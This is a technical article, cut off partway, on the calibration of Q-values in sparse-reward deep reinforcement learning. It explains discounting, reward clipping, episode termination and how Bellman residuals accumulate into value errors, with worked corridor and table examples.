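# Calibration of Q-values in sparse-reward deep reinforcement learning

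## Action values, sparse rewards and calibration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses many-layered neural networks to do this. Many such agents assign each available action a number, called its action value or Q-value, and usually take the action with the highest number. A Q-value is an estimate of the reward to follow if the agent takes that action now and behaves in some specified way afterwards, so people who build or supervise agents tend to read it as a forecast.

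Suppose a robot's network outputs 0.8 for closing the gripper. We can read this as an 80% chance that the grasp will succeed only if the output estimates a probability of success and such estimates match what happens. The network is calibrated if, over all the occasions on which it outputs about 0.8, the outcomes average about 0.8, and likewise for other values.

### What the number stands for

At each time step the agent is in a state s, such as a board position or a camera image, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, a single number, and arrives in a new state s′. The agent picks its actions using a policy π, which assigns each state either a fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting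 state to a final one.

The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives 15 steps later and 0.84 if it arrives 17 steps later. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it favours quicker routes to the same reward.

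*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines two kinds of expected return. The state value Vπ(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in s, even if π would choose differently, and follows π afterwards. The optimal versions, V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a), are the highest values any policy can reach. An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q∗(s, a), whereas with only V∗ it would also need to work out where each action leads.

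A Q-value is always defined for a particular policy, and in one special case it is also a probability. If the reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 1, then Qπ(s, a) is the probability that the episode succeeds if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) builds on a similar link between value estimation and success prediction for robot policies. With γ = 0.99, a Q-value is no longer a success probability, since 0.8 could mean that success is certain but 22 steps away.

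### Learning from whole returns or from the next estimate

The plainest way to estimate Qπ(s, a) is to take a in s, follow π to the end of the episode and write down the return. The average over many such episodes is a Monte Carlo estimate. An agent that learns as it goes can instead nudge its estimate after each episode:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [G − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. On average, the target G equals the action value being estimated. But single returns vary a lot because each one depends on many chance events, and the agent learns nothing until the episode ends.

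Bootstrapping avoids the wait. The return obeys Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, so the agent can take one step, observe the reward, and put its own current estimate in place of the rest. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, of that one transition. Its average over everything that can follow the action is the Bellman residual. When the residual is zero for every state and action, the estimates satisfy Bellman's equation, whose only solution is Q∗.

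Because of the maximum in its update, Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the highest-valued action from the next step on (the greedy policy), even if the agent sometimes acts at random while collecting data. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to Q∗ if they are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

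The training method affects calibration because Monte Carlo training compares each Q-value with an observed return, while bootstrapped training compares it mostly with another estimate. Bootstrapped Q-values can therefore be nearly consistent with one another and still be far from the true values. François-Lavet and colleagues also describe a compromise, the n-step return, which adds up n real rewards before using an estimate for the rest.

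### Deep Q-networks and critics

A table is impractical for game screens, which have far more possible states than an agent could visit. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces the table with a neural network. This deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four frames of an Atari game as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It has one output for each valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), so a single pass computes all the Q-values for the current state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest output, but with a small probability it picks at random to keep exploring. It stores its transitions in a replay buffer of the million most recent frames and trains on random batches of 32. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between successive frames, and the buffer lets the network learn from each experience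 many times.

The better-known 2015 version of DQN also has a target network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes this as a copy of the main network whose weights stay frozen for a fixed number of steps and are then updated to match the main network's. The Q-learning target comes from the frozen copy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the procedure as a sequence of supervised regression problems, which is accurate except that the labels come from an earlier version of the same network. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning does not apply to this procedure.

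Taking a maximum over actions is difficult when the actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods avoid this by using an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values for that policy. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the critic may learn V, Q or the advantage, Q − V. A critic that learns Q by one-step bootstrapping uses the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where the actor π chooses the next action. Its estimates therefore apply to the current actor and become outdated when the actor changes.

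### A corridor with one reward

Mnih and colleagues write that the reward signal these agents learn from is frequently "sparse, noisy and delayed". A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions, as in a board game that gives a reward only for the final result.

This example uses a corridor of four squares with an exit beyond the fourth, a slightly longer version of a grid world in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can step right or left, and a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Every step gives a reward of 0 except the step through the exit, which gives 1 and ends the episode. All Q-values start at 0, and γ = 0.9. With η = 1, each update replaces the old estimate with the target. In each sweep, the agent walks from square 1 to the exit and updates the Q-value of stepping right in each square as it passes.

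In sweep 1, the targets for squares 1 to 3 are 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because there is no reward there and the next square's estimates are still 0. Only square 4's estimate changes, to 1. In sweep 2, the target for square 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Square 2's estimate stays at 0 because the agent updated it before square 3's estimate changed.

| Q-value of stepping right | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
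|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value of the reward moves back one square per sweep. The agent walks straight to the exit every time, so the return from square 1 is always 0.729, but after three sweeps the estimate for square 1 is still 0. The estimate for square 4 has been exact since the first sweep. A smaller learning rate makes this contrast much worse. With η = 0.1, the estimate for square 1 after the fourth sweep is only 0.1⁴ × 0.729, or about 0.00007.

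The delay comes from one-step bootstrapping and the order of the updates. A Monte Carlo update at the end of the first episode would set the values of all four squares correctly, and so would a bootstrapped sweep that ran backwards from the exit. Random draws from a replay buffer give a delay somewhere in between.

### Level, order and performance

People often conflate three things they want from Q-values: calibration, discrimination and performance. Calibration concerns the level of the estimates, for example whether returns average 0.8 where the estimates are near 0.8. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects this level by grouping logged state-action pairs with similar predicted values. Discrimination is whether better prospects get higher estimates than worse ones, regardless of the exact numbers. Performance is how much reward the agent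 collects.

A state with two actions is enough to show how these differ. Suppose a task's only reward is a 1 at the end, and the true expected return is 0.80 for action A and 0.70 for action B.

| | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | Largest error | Action taken | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | A | 0.80 |
| Network 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | A | 0.80 |
| Network 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.06 | B | 0.70 |

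Network 1 predicts returns above 1, which are impossible in this task, yet an agent that uses it always chooses the better action. Network 2's estimates are within 0.06 of the true values for both actions, but they lead the agent to choose the worse one. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all values were uniformly too high, the agent would still prefer the same actions, so its policy would not necessarily be worse. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order of the values, such as multiplying them all by ten.

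Whether the agent chooses the best action depends on how large the errors are relative to the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) calls the action gap. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimated value. Here the gap is 0.10, and Network 2's errors are just over half of it. The paper also introduces learning rules that widen the gap by pushing the values of inferior actions below their Q∗ values, which makes them less accurate as estimates of Q∗ by design. Adding these rules to DQN took a one-line change, and the resulting agents clearly outperformed the original on Atari games.

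When two actions have similar values, choosing the wrong one once loses little, but choosing it repeatedly can lose a lot. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes the first point, and also observes that confusing two actions is more likely when the gap between them is small. In a long corridor with γ = 0.99, a step left wastes two steps, so where stepping right is worth 0.80, stepping left is worth about 0.784. Underestimating right by 0.01 and overestimating left by 0.01 would hardly matter in a forecast, but it reverses their order. An agent with those errors turns back every time it reaches that square and never gets out. Each turn loses only about 0.016, because Q∗ for stepping left assumes optimal behaviour from then on, but the discounted losses from turning back forever add up to the whole 0.80.

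Correct Q-values do not guarantee a useful ranking of actions. Murphy's overview makes this point with γ = 1, and it also applies to the corridor. The agent can always still reach the exit there, so Q∗ is 1 for every action in every square. A network that outputs 1 everywhere is exactly right, but it gives the agent no reason to step right instead of left.

Published measurements sometimes conflate level and order. *MA-WAM* (2026), on planning for teams of agents with a learned model of their environment, reports the "calibration" of predicted returns by standardising predicted and realised returns within each setting and then correlating them. The median rank correlations are between 0.69 and 0.85 across three families of benchmarks. Standardising removes the level, so predictions ten times too large would score the same, and the correlations are therefore good evidence of discrimination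 but not of calibration in the usual sense.

*Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests language-model agents on simulated household and shopping tasks, measuring numerical error and rank agreement separately against held-out returns. Its method cut numerical error by 34.3% on the household tasks and 16.8% on the shopping tasks, compared with Monte Carlo estimates from single trajectories. The error calculation first subtracts each comparison group's average, so it tests whether the differences between actions have the right size, but not whether the overall level of the values is correct.

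Performance has to be measured separately from calibration. A critic that outputs 0.02 for a robot that succeeds once in fifty attempts is perfectly calibrated, even though the robot almost always fails. Rising Q-values don't show that an agent is improving, either. Mnih and colleagues tracked the average maximum Q-value on a fixed set of states as a gauge of progress because it rose much more smoothly than the game scores. Two years later, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on more games and found that in some of them the Q-values rose far above the returns the agent actually obtained, and the scores dropped as the overestimation began.

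## What a Q-value predicts and how it differs from the score

The Q-values that van Hasselt and colleagues measured were too high, but even a correct Q-value can be far from the score. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained agents on 57 Atari games using algorithms including Double DQN, the DQN variant that van Hasselt and colleagues designed to reduce overestimation. Double DQN's average final score in Atlantis was 797,435 points, but no correct Q-value for that agent could exceed 100. Training clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1 and discounts with γ = 0.99, so the largest possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

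*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines the score as the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode. The score includes points the agent has already earned, while a Q-value covers only future rewards. Most of the other differences come from choices that designers make to ease training. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many agents do not directly optimise the objective on which researchers evaluate them.

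### Discounting

With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps account for 63% of the total weight in the return. An Atari agent usually chooses an action every four frames, at 60 frames per second, so 100 steps last less than seven seconds. A reward one minute away is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of its size.

Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. If an agent can either take a reward of 0.3 now and end the episode, or walk 200 steps to a guaranteed reward of 1, the second option has a discounted value of 0.134. An agent that maximises discounted return therefore takes the 0.3 and gets the lower total reward. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) gives a similar example and finds that total returns vary widely among cases with the same discounted return.

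Designers accept this because discounting makes learning easier. Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents generally perform better when they maximise the discounted sum, even though they are evaluated on the undiscounted one. The discount factor is therefore often a training setting rather than part of the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to collect 40 rewards in two clusters. The best discount factor was 0.938 when the clusters were tight and 0.969 when they were more spread out. A guaranteed reward of 1 that is 30 steps away is worth 0.15 under the first setting and 0.39 under the second.

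### Clipped and rescaled rewards

DQN clips rewards to at most 1, so a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, which can be worth 1,600 points, counts as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, not how much. Two pellets, worth 10 points each, therefore count for more than the ghost. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, including Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but overall results tend to be good because many Atari games reward frequent scoring.

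Reward clipping has no effect when the only reward is a 1 for success, but it matters in sparse tasks that give different rewards for different outcomes. If a robot gets 2 for a partly folded cloth and 10 for a fully folded one, clipping turns both rewards into 1, and nobody can recover the difference from the Q-value.

Other ways of handling large rewards keep the information but change the scale of the output. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two. One normalises the training targets to mean 0 and variance 1. The other, used by several large Atari agents including Agent57, trains the network to output h(Q), where h is a function that squashes large values. Anyone who reads such an output as a return must first undo the transformation. For squashed values, applying the inverse of h gives the exact expected return only if the return is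 not random. If h were the square root and the return were equally likely to be 0 or 100, the network would learn the average of 0 and 10, which is 5. Squaring that gives 25, but the expected return is 50.

### Where the episode ends

A bootstrapped target includes no rewards after a terminal state, so the choice of terminal states determines which rewards the Q-value covers. The 2015 version of DQN ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but evaluation episodes lasted the whole game. An agent about to lose the first of three lives can therefore have a correct Q-value near 0 even if it will earn most of its score later. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. *ReBound* (2026) shows the same effect in agile driving, where Q estimates the return only up to the first collision if a collision ends the episode.

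A time limit may or may not be part of the task. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning tasks, separates termination, where reaching a certain state ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. The value after termination is 0. After truncation, the learning algorithm should use its estimate of the last state's value, because the agent could have carried on. The resulting Q-value predicts the return without the time limit. If a certain success is 30 steps away but the limit is 10 steps away, the correct Q-value is 0.74 even though the episode will return 0.

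If the time limit is a real part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a tabular Q-learning agent in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and an episode lasted at most three steps. Without the remaining time as an input, the agent averaged over cases where a move led to the next square and cases where the same move ended the episode. Pardo and colleagues derive a formula that gives a value of about 12 to a square four steps from the larger goal, even though no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there. If the other goal is also out of reach, the best possible return from that square is 0, which the agent gets by standing still. An agent with a separate table for each time step learned to stand still in such squares.

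Treating every time-out as a failure causes the opposite error when the time limit was set only for convenience, and the values systematically understate how good the policy is. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in recorded robot episodes, where the data do not show whether a robot had failed or just needed more time.

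### Bonuses and entropy terms

When rewards are rare, designers often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If one critic learns from the sum of the task reward and the bonus, its Q-value predicts the future total of both. Before the agent has found any task reward, any accurate part of the Q-value comes from the bonus. The bonus usually shrinks as states become familiar, so the correct Q-value changes during training even when the policy stays the same. Training one output for the task reward and another for the bonus separates the two predictions.

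Entropy terms have a similar effect. Entropy measures how random a policy's choice is, and an algorithm such as soft actor-critic rewards it in order to keep the agent exploring. Its critic trains towards

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where the policy draws a′ and α sets the weight of the entropy term. Consider an agent that chooses evenly between two actions for ever in a task it can never solve. Each later choice has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, these terms add up to 0.01 × 0.69 × 99, so the correct Q-value is about 0.69 while the chance of success is zero. With continuous actions the entropy can be negative, and the Q-value may then be lower than the expected task return.

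### Which policy acts afterwards

Q-learning predicts returns for the greedy policy, but the agent collects its data with a different policy. In the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, the agent's actions were all random at first, and the random share fell to 1% over the first million steps.

Even a small share of random actions can greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose an agent follows a 20-step path along a cliff. Its greedy actions always succeed, but it acts at random 10% of the time, and half of those random actions are fatal. The chance of success is 1 for the greedy policy and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for the exploring one. A correct Q-value for the greedy policy would therefore look badly overconfident when compared with the results of training episodes. Nagarajan and colleagues used a rate of one random action in a thousand for evaluation, which would raise the chance of success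 in this example to 99%.

The optimal policy is a third policy whose returns can be compared with the Q-values, and this comparison can also give a different result. The corridor agent that kept turning back forever had Q-values within 0.01 of Q∗ for the two actions it confused, but those Q-values differed from its own returns by about 0.8. For an actor-critic method, the comparison is usually with the current actor, including any randomness assumed in the critic's target.

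### One number for probability and delay

Many sparse-reward tasks pay a single reward of 1 for success and nothing else. Let T be the delay, the number of steps between the action and that reward. If the episode succeeds, the only non-zero term in the return is γᵀ. If it fails, every term is zero. With 1(success) standing for 1 in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one, the return is γᵀ × 1(success), and the Q-value is its average under the target policy:

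Q(s, a) = E[γᵀ × 1(success)] = P(success) × E[γᵀ | success]

The Q-value is thus the probability of success multiplied by a discount for delay, two things people would like to know separately. At γ = 0.99, guaranteed success 200 steps away gives a Q-value of 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134, and so does a 13.4% chance of immediate success. A guaranteed reward about 458 steps away has a Q-value of only 0.01. The table shows four prospects with the same Q-value at γ = 0.99, along with two other quantities that distinguish them.

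| Chance of success | Delay if successful | Q at γ = 0.99 | Q at γ = 0.999 | Chance of success within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 steps | 0.134 | 0.819 | 0% |
| 50% | 131 steps | 0.134 | 0.439 | 0% |
| 25% | 62 steps | 0.134 | 0.235 | 25% |
| 13.4% | none | 0.134 | 0.134 | 13.4% |

The probability of success and the average delay are not enough to determine the Q-value. If success is certain but comes immediately half the time and after 400 steps the other half, the average delay is 200 steps. The Q-value is 0.51, almost four times as high as for a fixed delay of 200 steps.

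Along a successful path, the Q-value rises by about 1% per step because the reward is getting closer. It can climb from 0.134 to 1 while the probability of success stays at 100%, so a rising Q-value is weak evidence that the agent's prospects have improved. It is also hard to infer distance from the value, because the value depends on the probability of success too. Wang and colleagues use a value that is −1 at the goal and 1 − 2γᵏ when the robot is k steps from completing the task, and they solve for k to get the number of steps left. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.73 corresponds to 200 steps if success is certain, but a 13.4% chance of immediate success has the same average value.

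A limit on the episode's length narrows the possibilities. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that when an episode lasts at most H steps,

γᴴ × P(success) ≤ expected discounted return ≤ P(success)

If H steps remain after an action, the probability of success therefore lies between Q and Q/γᴴ. For a correct Q-value of 0.134 with 200 steps left, the probability could be anywhere from 13.4% to 100%. With 20 steps left, it is between 13.4% and 16.4%. The ambiguity is thus minor in short tasks and severe in long ones, where sparse rewards cause the most trouble. It disappears if every episode has the same fixed length and the reward always comes at the same step, because the discount is then a known factor and dividing Q by it gives the probability of success.

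The product also affects what the agent does. At γ = 0.99, it should prefer an immediate 20% chance of success to a certain success 200 steps away. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the probability of success and only then minimises the number of steps. How close γ must be depends on the task.

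### Separating the two

The simplest remedy is to set γ = 1, so that a correct Q-value is again the probability of success. This works only in tasks that end. If a time limit can end them, "success" means success before the limit.

With γ = 1, the agent has no reason to hurry, as in the corridor. Training can also be less stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that deep networks generally perform much more stably with a lower discount factor, even when the objective has no discounting. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), De Asis, Chan and colleagues found that DQN without a target network diverged immediately at γ = 1 in a simulated lunar-landing task. Setting γ slightly below 1 only partly solves these problems. By a formula from Adalat and colleagues, γ must be about 0.99995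 to keep the gap between return and success probability below 0.01 in episodes of up to 200 steps, and values over such long horizons are hard to learn. A designer who wants both a fast agent and a readable forecast can use the discounted Q-values to choose actions and train a separate undiscounted output for the same policy.

Another remedy is to learn values for several discount factors. Two are enough when the delay is fixed. In the second row of the table, the ratio of the two Q-values is 0.439/0.134 = 3.28, which must equal (0.999/0.99)ᵀ. Solving this gives T = 131, and therefore a probability of 50%. When the delay varies, two values no longer determine the probability, and each further discount factor adds one constraint on the distribution of delays.

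Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, give an efficient way to learn such values. For discount factors γ₁ < γ₂, they learn V₁ and the difference W = V₂ − V₁, which obeys its own Bellman equation:

W(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁) V₁(s′) + γ₂ W(s′)]

The shorter-horizon value of the next state takes the place of the reward, and adding V₁ and W gives V₂. The same construction extends to a series of discount factors. By default, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) doubles from one discount factor to the next. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) found in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that learning many horizons at once often improved a strong Atari agent, so the extra outputs may also help performance.

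Learning Q-values for several discount factors requires an extra output for each one and more settings to choose. Romoff and colleagues report gains on Atari, but in games with dense rewards, so the benefit with sparse rewards is less certain. Errors in the Q-values also distort the inferred delay more when the discount factors are close together. An error of 5% in one Q-value shifts the inferred delay by about 5 steps for the pair 0.99 and 0.999, but by about 48 steps for 0.99 and 0.991. All the Q-values must also describe the same policy. If each output uses its own maximum over actions, as in Q-learning, each has its own greedy policy, and comparing them no longer isolates the delay.

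De Asis and colleagues define the fixed-horizon value qʰ(s, a) as the expected sum of the next h rewards. For a fixed policy, the training target for horizon h is the next reward plus the estimate for horizon h − 1 at the next state, and the value for horizon 0 is exactly 0. No estimate bootstraps from itself, which removes a common source of instability. If the only reward is a single 1 for success and there is no discounting, qʰ is the probability of success within h steps. Subtracting qʰ⁻¹ from qʰ then gives the probability of success at exactly step h.

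This detail requires a value function for every horizon up to the longest one, H, and an update to each at every step. Using n real rewards per update reduces the number of value functions to H/n. For H = 100 and n = 10, the work per step falls from 100 operations to 19, but the likely time of the reward can then be read only to within a block of 10 steps. De Asis and colleagues note that the saving may be lost when the agent is also improving its policy, because every horizon has its own best action and the method requires all of them. Rewards beyond H don't count toward the value, so with H = 100 the first two prospects in the table both have a value of 0.

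### A checklist for the comparison

A Q-value should match an average over many episodes, and the answers to eight questions determine what to average. The right-hand column gives the answers for Nagarajan and colleagues' Double DQN agents.

| Question | Example: Double DQN on Atari |
|---|---|
| Is the network's output a return, or is it normalised or squashed? | A return |
| Which rewards count, and does training clip or rescale them? | Game points, clipped to between −1 and 1 |
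| Does training add exploration bonuses or entropy terms? | No |
| What is the discount factor, or the fixed number of steps? | γ = 0.99, with no fixed number of steps |
| Which events end the sum? | The end of the game, but not the loss of a life |
| What happens at a time limit? | In evaluation, the last Q-value stands in for the rest of a game cut off at 30 minutes |
| Which policy acts after the first action? | The current network's greedy policy, which evaluation approximates with 0.1% random actions |
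| In what environment does it act? | Atari games in which the simulator repeats the previous action 25% of the time |

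## How value errors build up between an action and a distant reward

The checklist specifies which return a Q-value should match, but a bootstrapped critic can still miss that return by a wide margin. The critic trains each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so an error close to the reward can propagate back to the first action.

### The error-sum identity

Suppose the target policy always picks the same action in a given state, and each action has only one possible result. The agent then passes through a fixed chain of states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, and the value at the end, s_H, is 0 by definition. Let Qₜ be the critic's estimate at step t and Qπₜ the true value, and leave out discounting for now. Two gaps matter:

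Bellman residual: eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

Value error: εₜ = Qₜ − Qπₜ

The residual is the TD error with its sign reversed, so a positive residual means the estimate is above its target. Anyone with the critic and the data can compute the residual, but computing the value error requires the true value.

True values satisfy Qπₜ = rₜ + Qπₜ₊₁. Substituting this into the residual gives eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁, or εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁. The same step applies to εₜ₊₁, then to εₜ₊₂, and so on to the end of the chain, where the error is 0:

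εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and notes that it holds for any critic at any point in training. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) had already proved a more general version that allows for random outcomes and a discount factor. In that version, the value error is the expected discounted sum of the residuals at the states and actions the target policy will visit from that point on.

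The corridor example illustrates the identity. After the first sweep, the estimates for the four squares were 0, 0, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. Only square 3, next to the reward, has a non-zero residual, 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9, and that residual accounts for all the error in the corridor. Squares 1 and 2 match their targets exactly, yet their value errors are 0.9² × (−0.9) = −0.729 and 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81.

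### How fast the errors add up

How large the sum gets depends on how the residuals relate to one another. Xu and colleagues model them as random noise across training runs. They assume that each residual averages zero, that all residuals have the same variance whatever the length of the chain, and that residuals at different steps are at most weakly correlated. The variances of uncorrelated terms add up, and on a deterministic chain the TD loss (the mean squared TD error) estimates the variance of one term. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) at the start of the chain is then

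RMSE ≈ √(H × TD loss)

With H = 400 and a loss of 0.0001, a typical residual is 0.01 and the RMSE is √0.04 = 0.2. If the only reward is 1 for success, a critic that typically misses its targets by one percentage point would be off by about 20 points at the first action.

If the residuals all have the same sign, they don't cancel, and 400 residuals of 0.01 add up to an error of 4, the largest that a loss of 0.0001 allows over 400 steps. A critic whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 cannot be that far off. Its largest possible error is 1, which takes only 400 residuals of 0.0025 and corresponds to a loss of about 0.000006.

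Residuals can plausibly share a sign. Xu and colleagues describe a task with only negative rewards, where a network that shrinks its outputs slightly towards zero overestimates every target. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also tends to push errors upwards. By contrast, residuals that alternate in sign largely cancel, and a table trained to convergence on such a chain has no residuals. Neural networks usually keep some residuals because they fit values imperfectly, training stops at some point and the target network lags behind.

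A discount factor multiplies the residual k steps ahead by γᵏ, so distant residuals add almost nothing to the error. The table applies this to the 400-step chain, with a residual of 0.01 at every step. The last column shows the correct value at the start if success is certain and gives a reward of 1 on the final step.

| Discount factor | RMSE, uncorrelated residuals | Error, residuals of one sign | Correct value |
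|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

At γ = 0.99, lengthening the chain would hardly increase the error. But discounting has shrunk the value of the reward even more than the error. An RMSE of 0.07 is about four times the correct Q-value, so the cap on absolute error is of little use when the reward is distant. A lower discount factor may also reduce the residuals themselves, an effect not included in the table.

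### Why a small training loss proves little

In a sparse-reward task without discounting, the residual on most transitions is just the difference between neighbouring estimates. Only the transition that ends the episode ties the estimates to an outcome. Suppose a critic's estimates are too high by 0.2 at every step of the 400-step chain. Then 399 residuals are zero and the last is 0.2, so the mean squared residual is 0.04/400 = 0.0001. This is the same loss as before, but now every estimate along the path is wrong by 0.2.

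Fujimoto and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that a critic's residual, the difference between its estimate and its target, is a poor measure of its value error. They compare a critic that is too high by 1 everywhere with a critic whose errors are +1 or −1 at random. Both have an absolute value error of 1. At γ = 0.99, the constant error nearly cancels between the estimate and its target, leaving a residual of 0.01, while the random errors leave an average absolute residual of 1. If the constant error grows to 100, the two critics have the same average absolute residual, but the first critic's value error is 100 times larger. They prove that at this discount factor the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average absolute residual.

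Missing data removes even that upper limit on the value error. The paper's smallest example has two states and no rewards, so all true values are 0. The dataset contains the step from the first state to the second, but nothing about what follows. A critic can therefore assign any number C to the first state and C/γ to the second, which gives a residual of zero on the whole dataset but a value error of C. Similarly, if every robot episode in a log is cut off before success or failure, the data doesn't determine the overall level of the values.

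To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate expert policies for five simulated robots, using two methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both the estimate and its target to bring them together. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the estimate and holds the target fixed for a while, as DQN does. The table shows their results for the Humanoid robot, with value error as a fraction of the average true value. The noisy data came from a version of the expert that took a random action half the time and added noise to its other actions.

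| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own actions | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Expert's own actions | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noisy actions | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Noisy actions | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, residual minimisation had a residual thousands of times smaller but a value error six times larger. The data lacked the actions that the expert would take next, so the method could reduce its loss by changing its estimates for those actions instead of correcting its estimates for the actions in the data.

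Fujimoto and colleagues also found large value errors when no data was missing. They trained critics on a single complete episode of 1,000 steps, which contained every relevant transition. For the HalfCheetah robot, minimising the residual gave an average absolute residual of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39. Monte Carlo training gave a larger residual, 2.76, but a value error of only 2.75.

The residual can still give some information about value error when someone sticks to one method and tests on the target policy's own data. Among critics trained by residual minimisation and tested on the expert's own episodes, the residual's correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99 across the five robots. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four robots but only 0.11 on the Humanoid. On noisy test data, the correlation for residual minimisation was negative on all five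 robots. The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises was no better a guide than the residual. These robots earn reward at nearly every step, so the figures may not apply to sparse rewards, but the cancellation and missing-data arguments do.

An accurate critic can still have a large loss. If an action leads to immediate success half the time, the correct Q-value is 0.5 and every TD error is either +0.5 or −0.5, so a perfect critic has a squared loss of 0.25.

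### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of chain length with a task that resembles a combination lock. The task has H states in a fixed order and two actions. In each state, one action, chosen at random when the task is created, moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the rewards are not strictly sparse, but they don't indicate which action is right until the agent gets there. The correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

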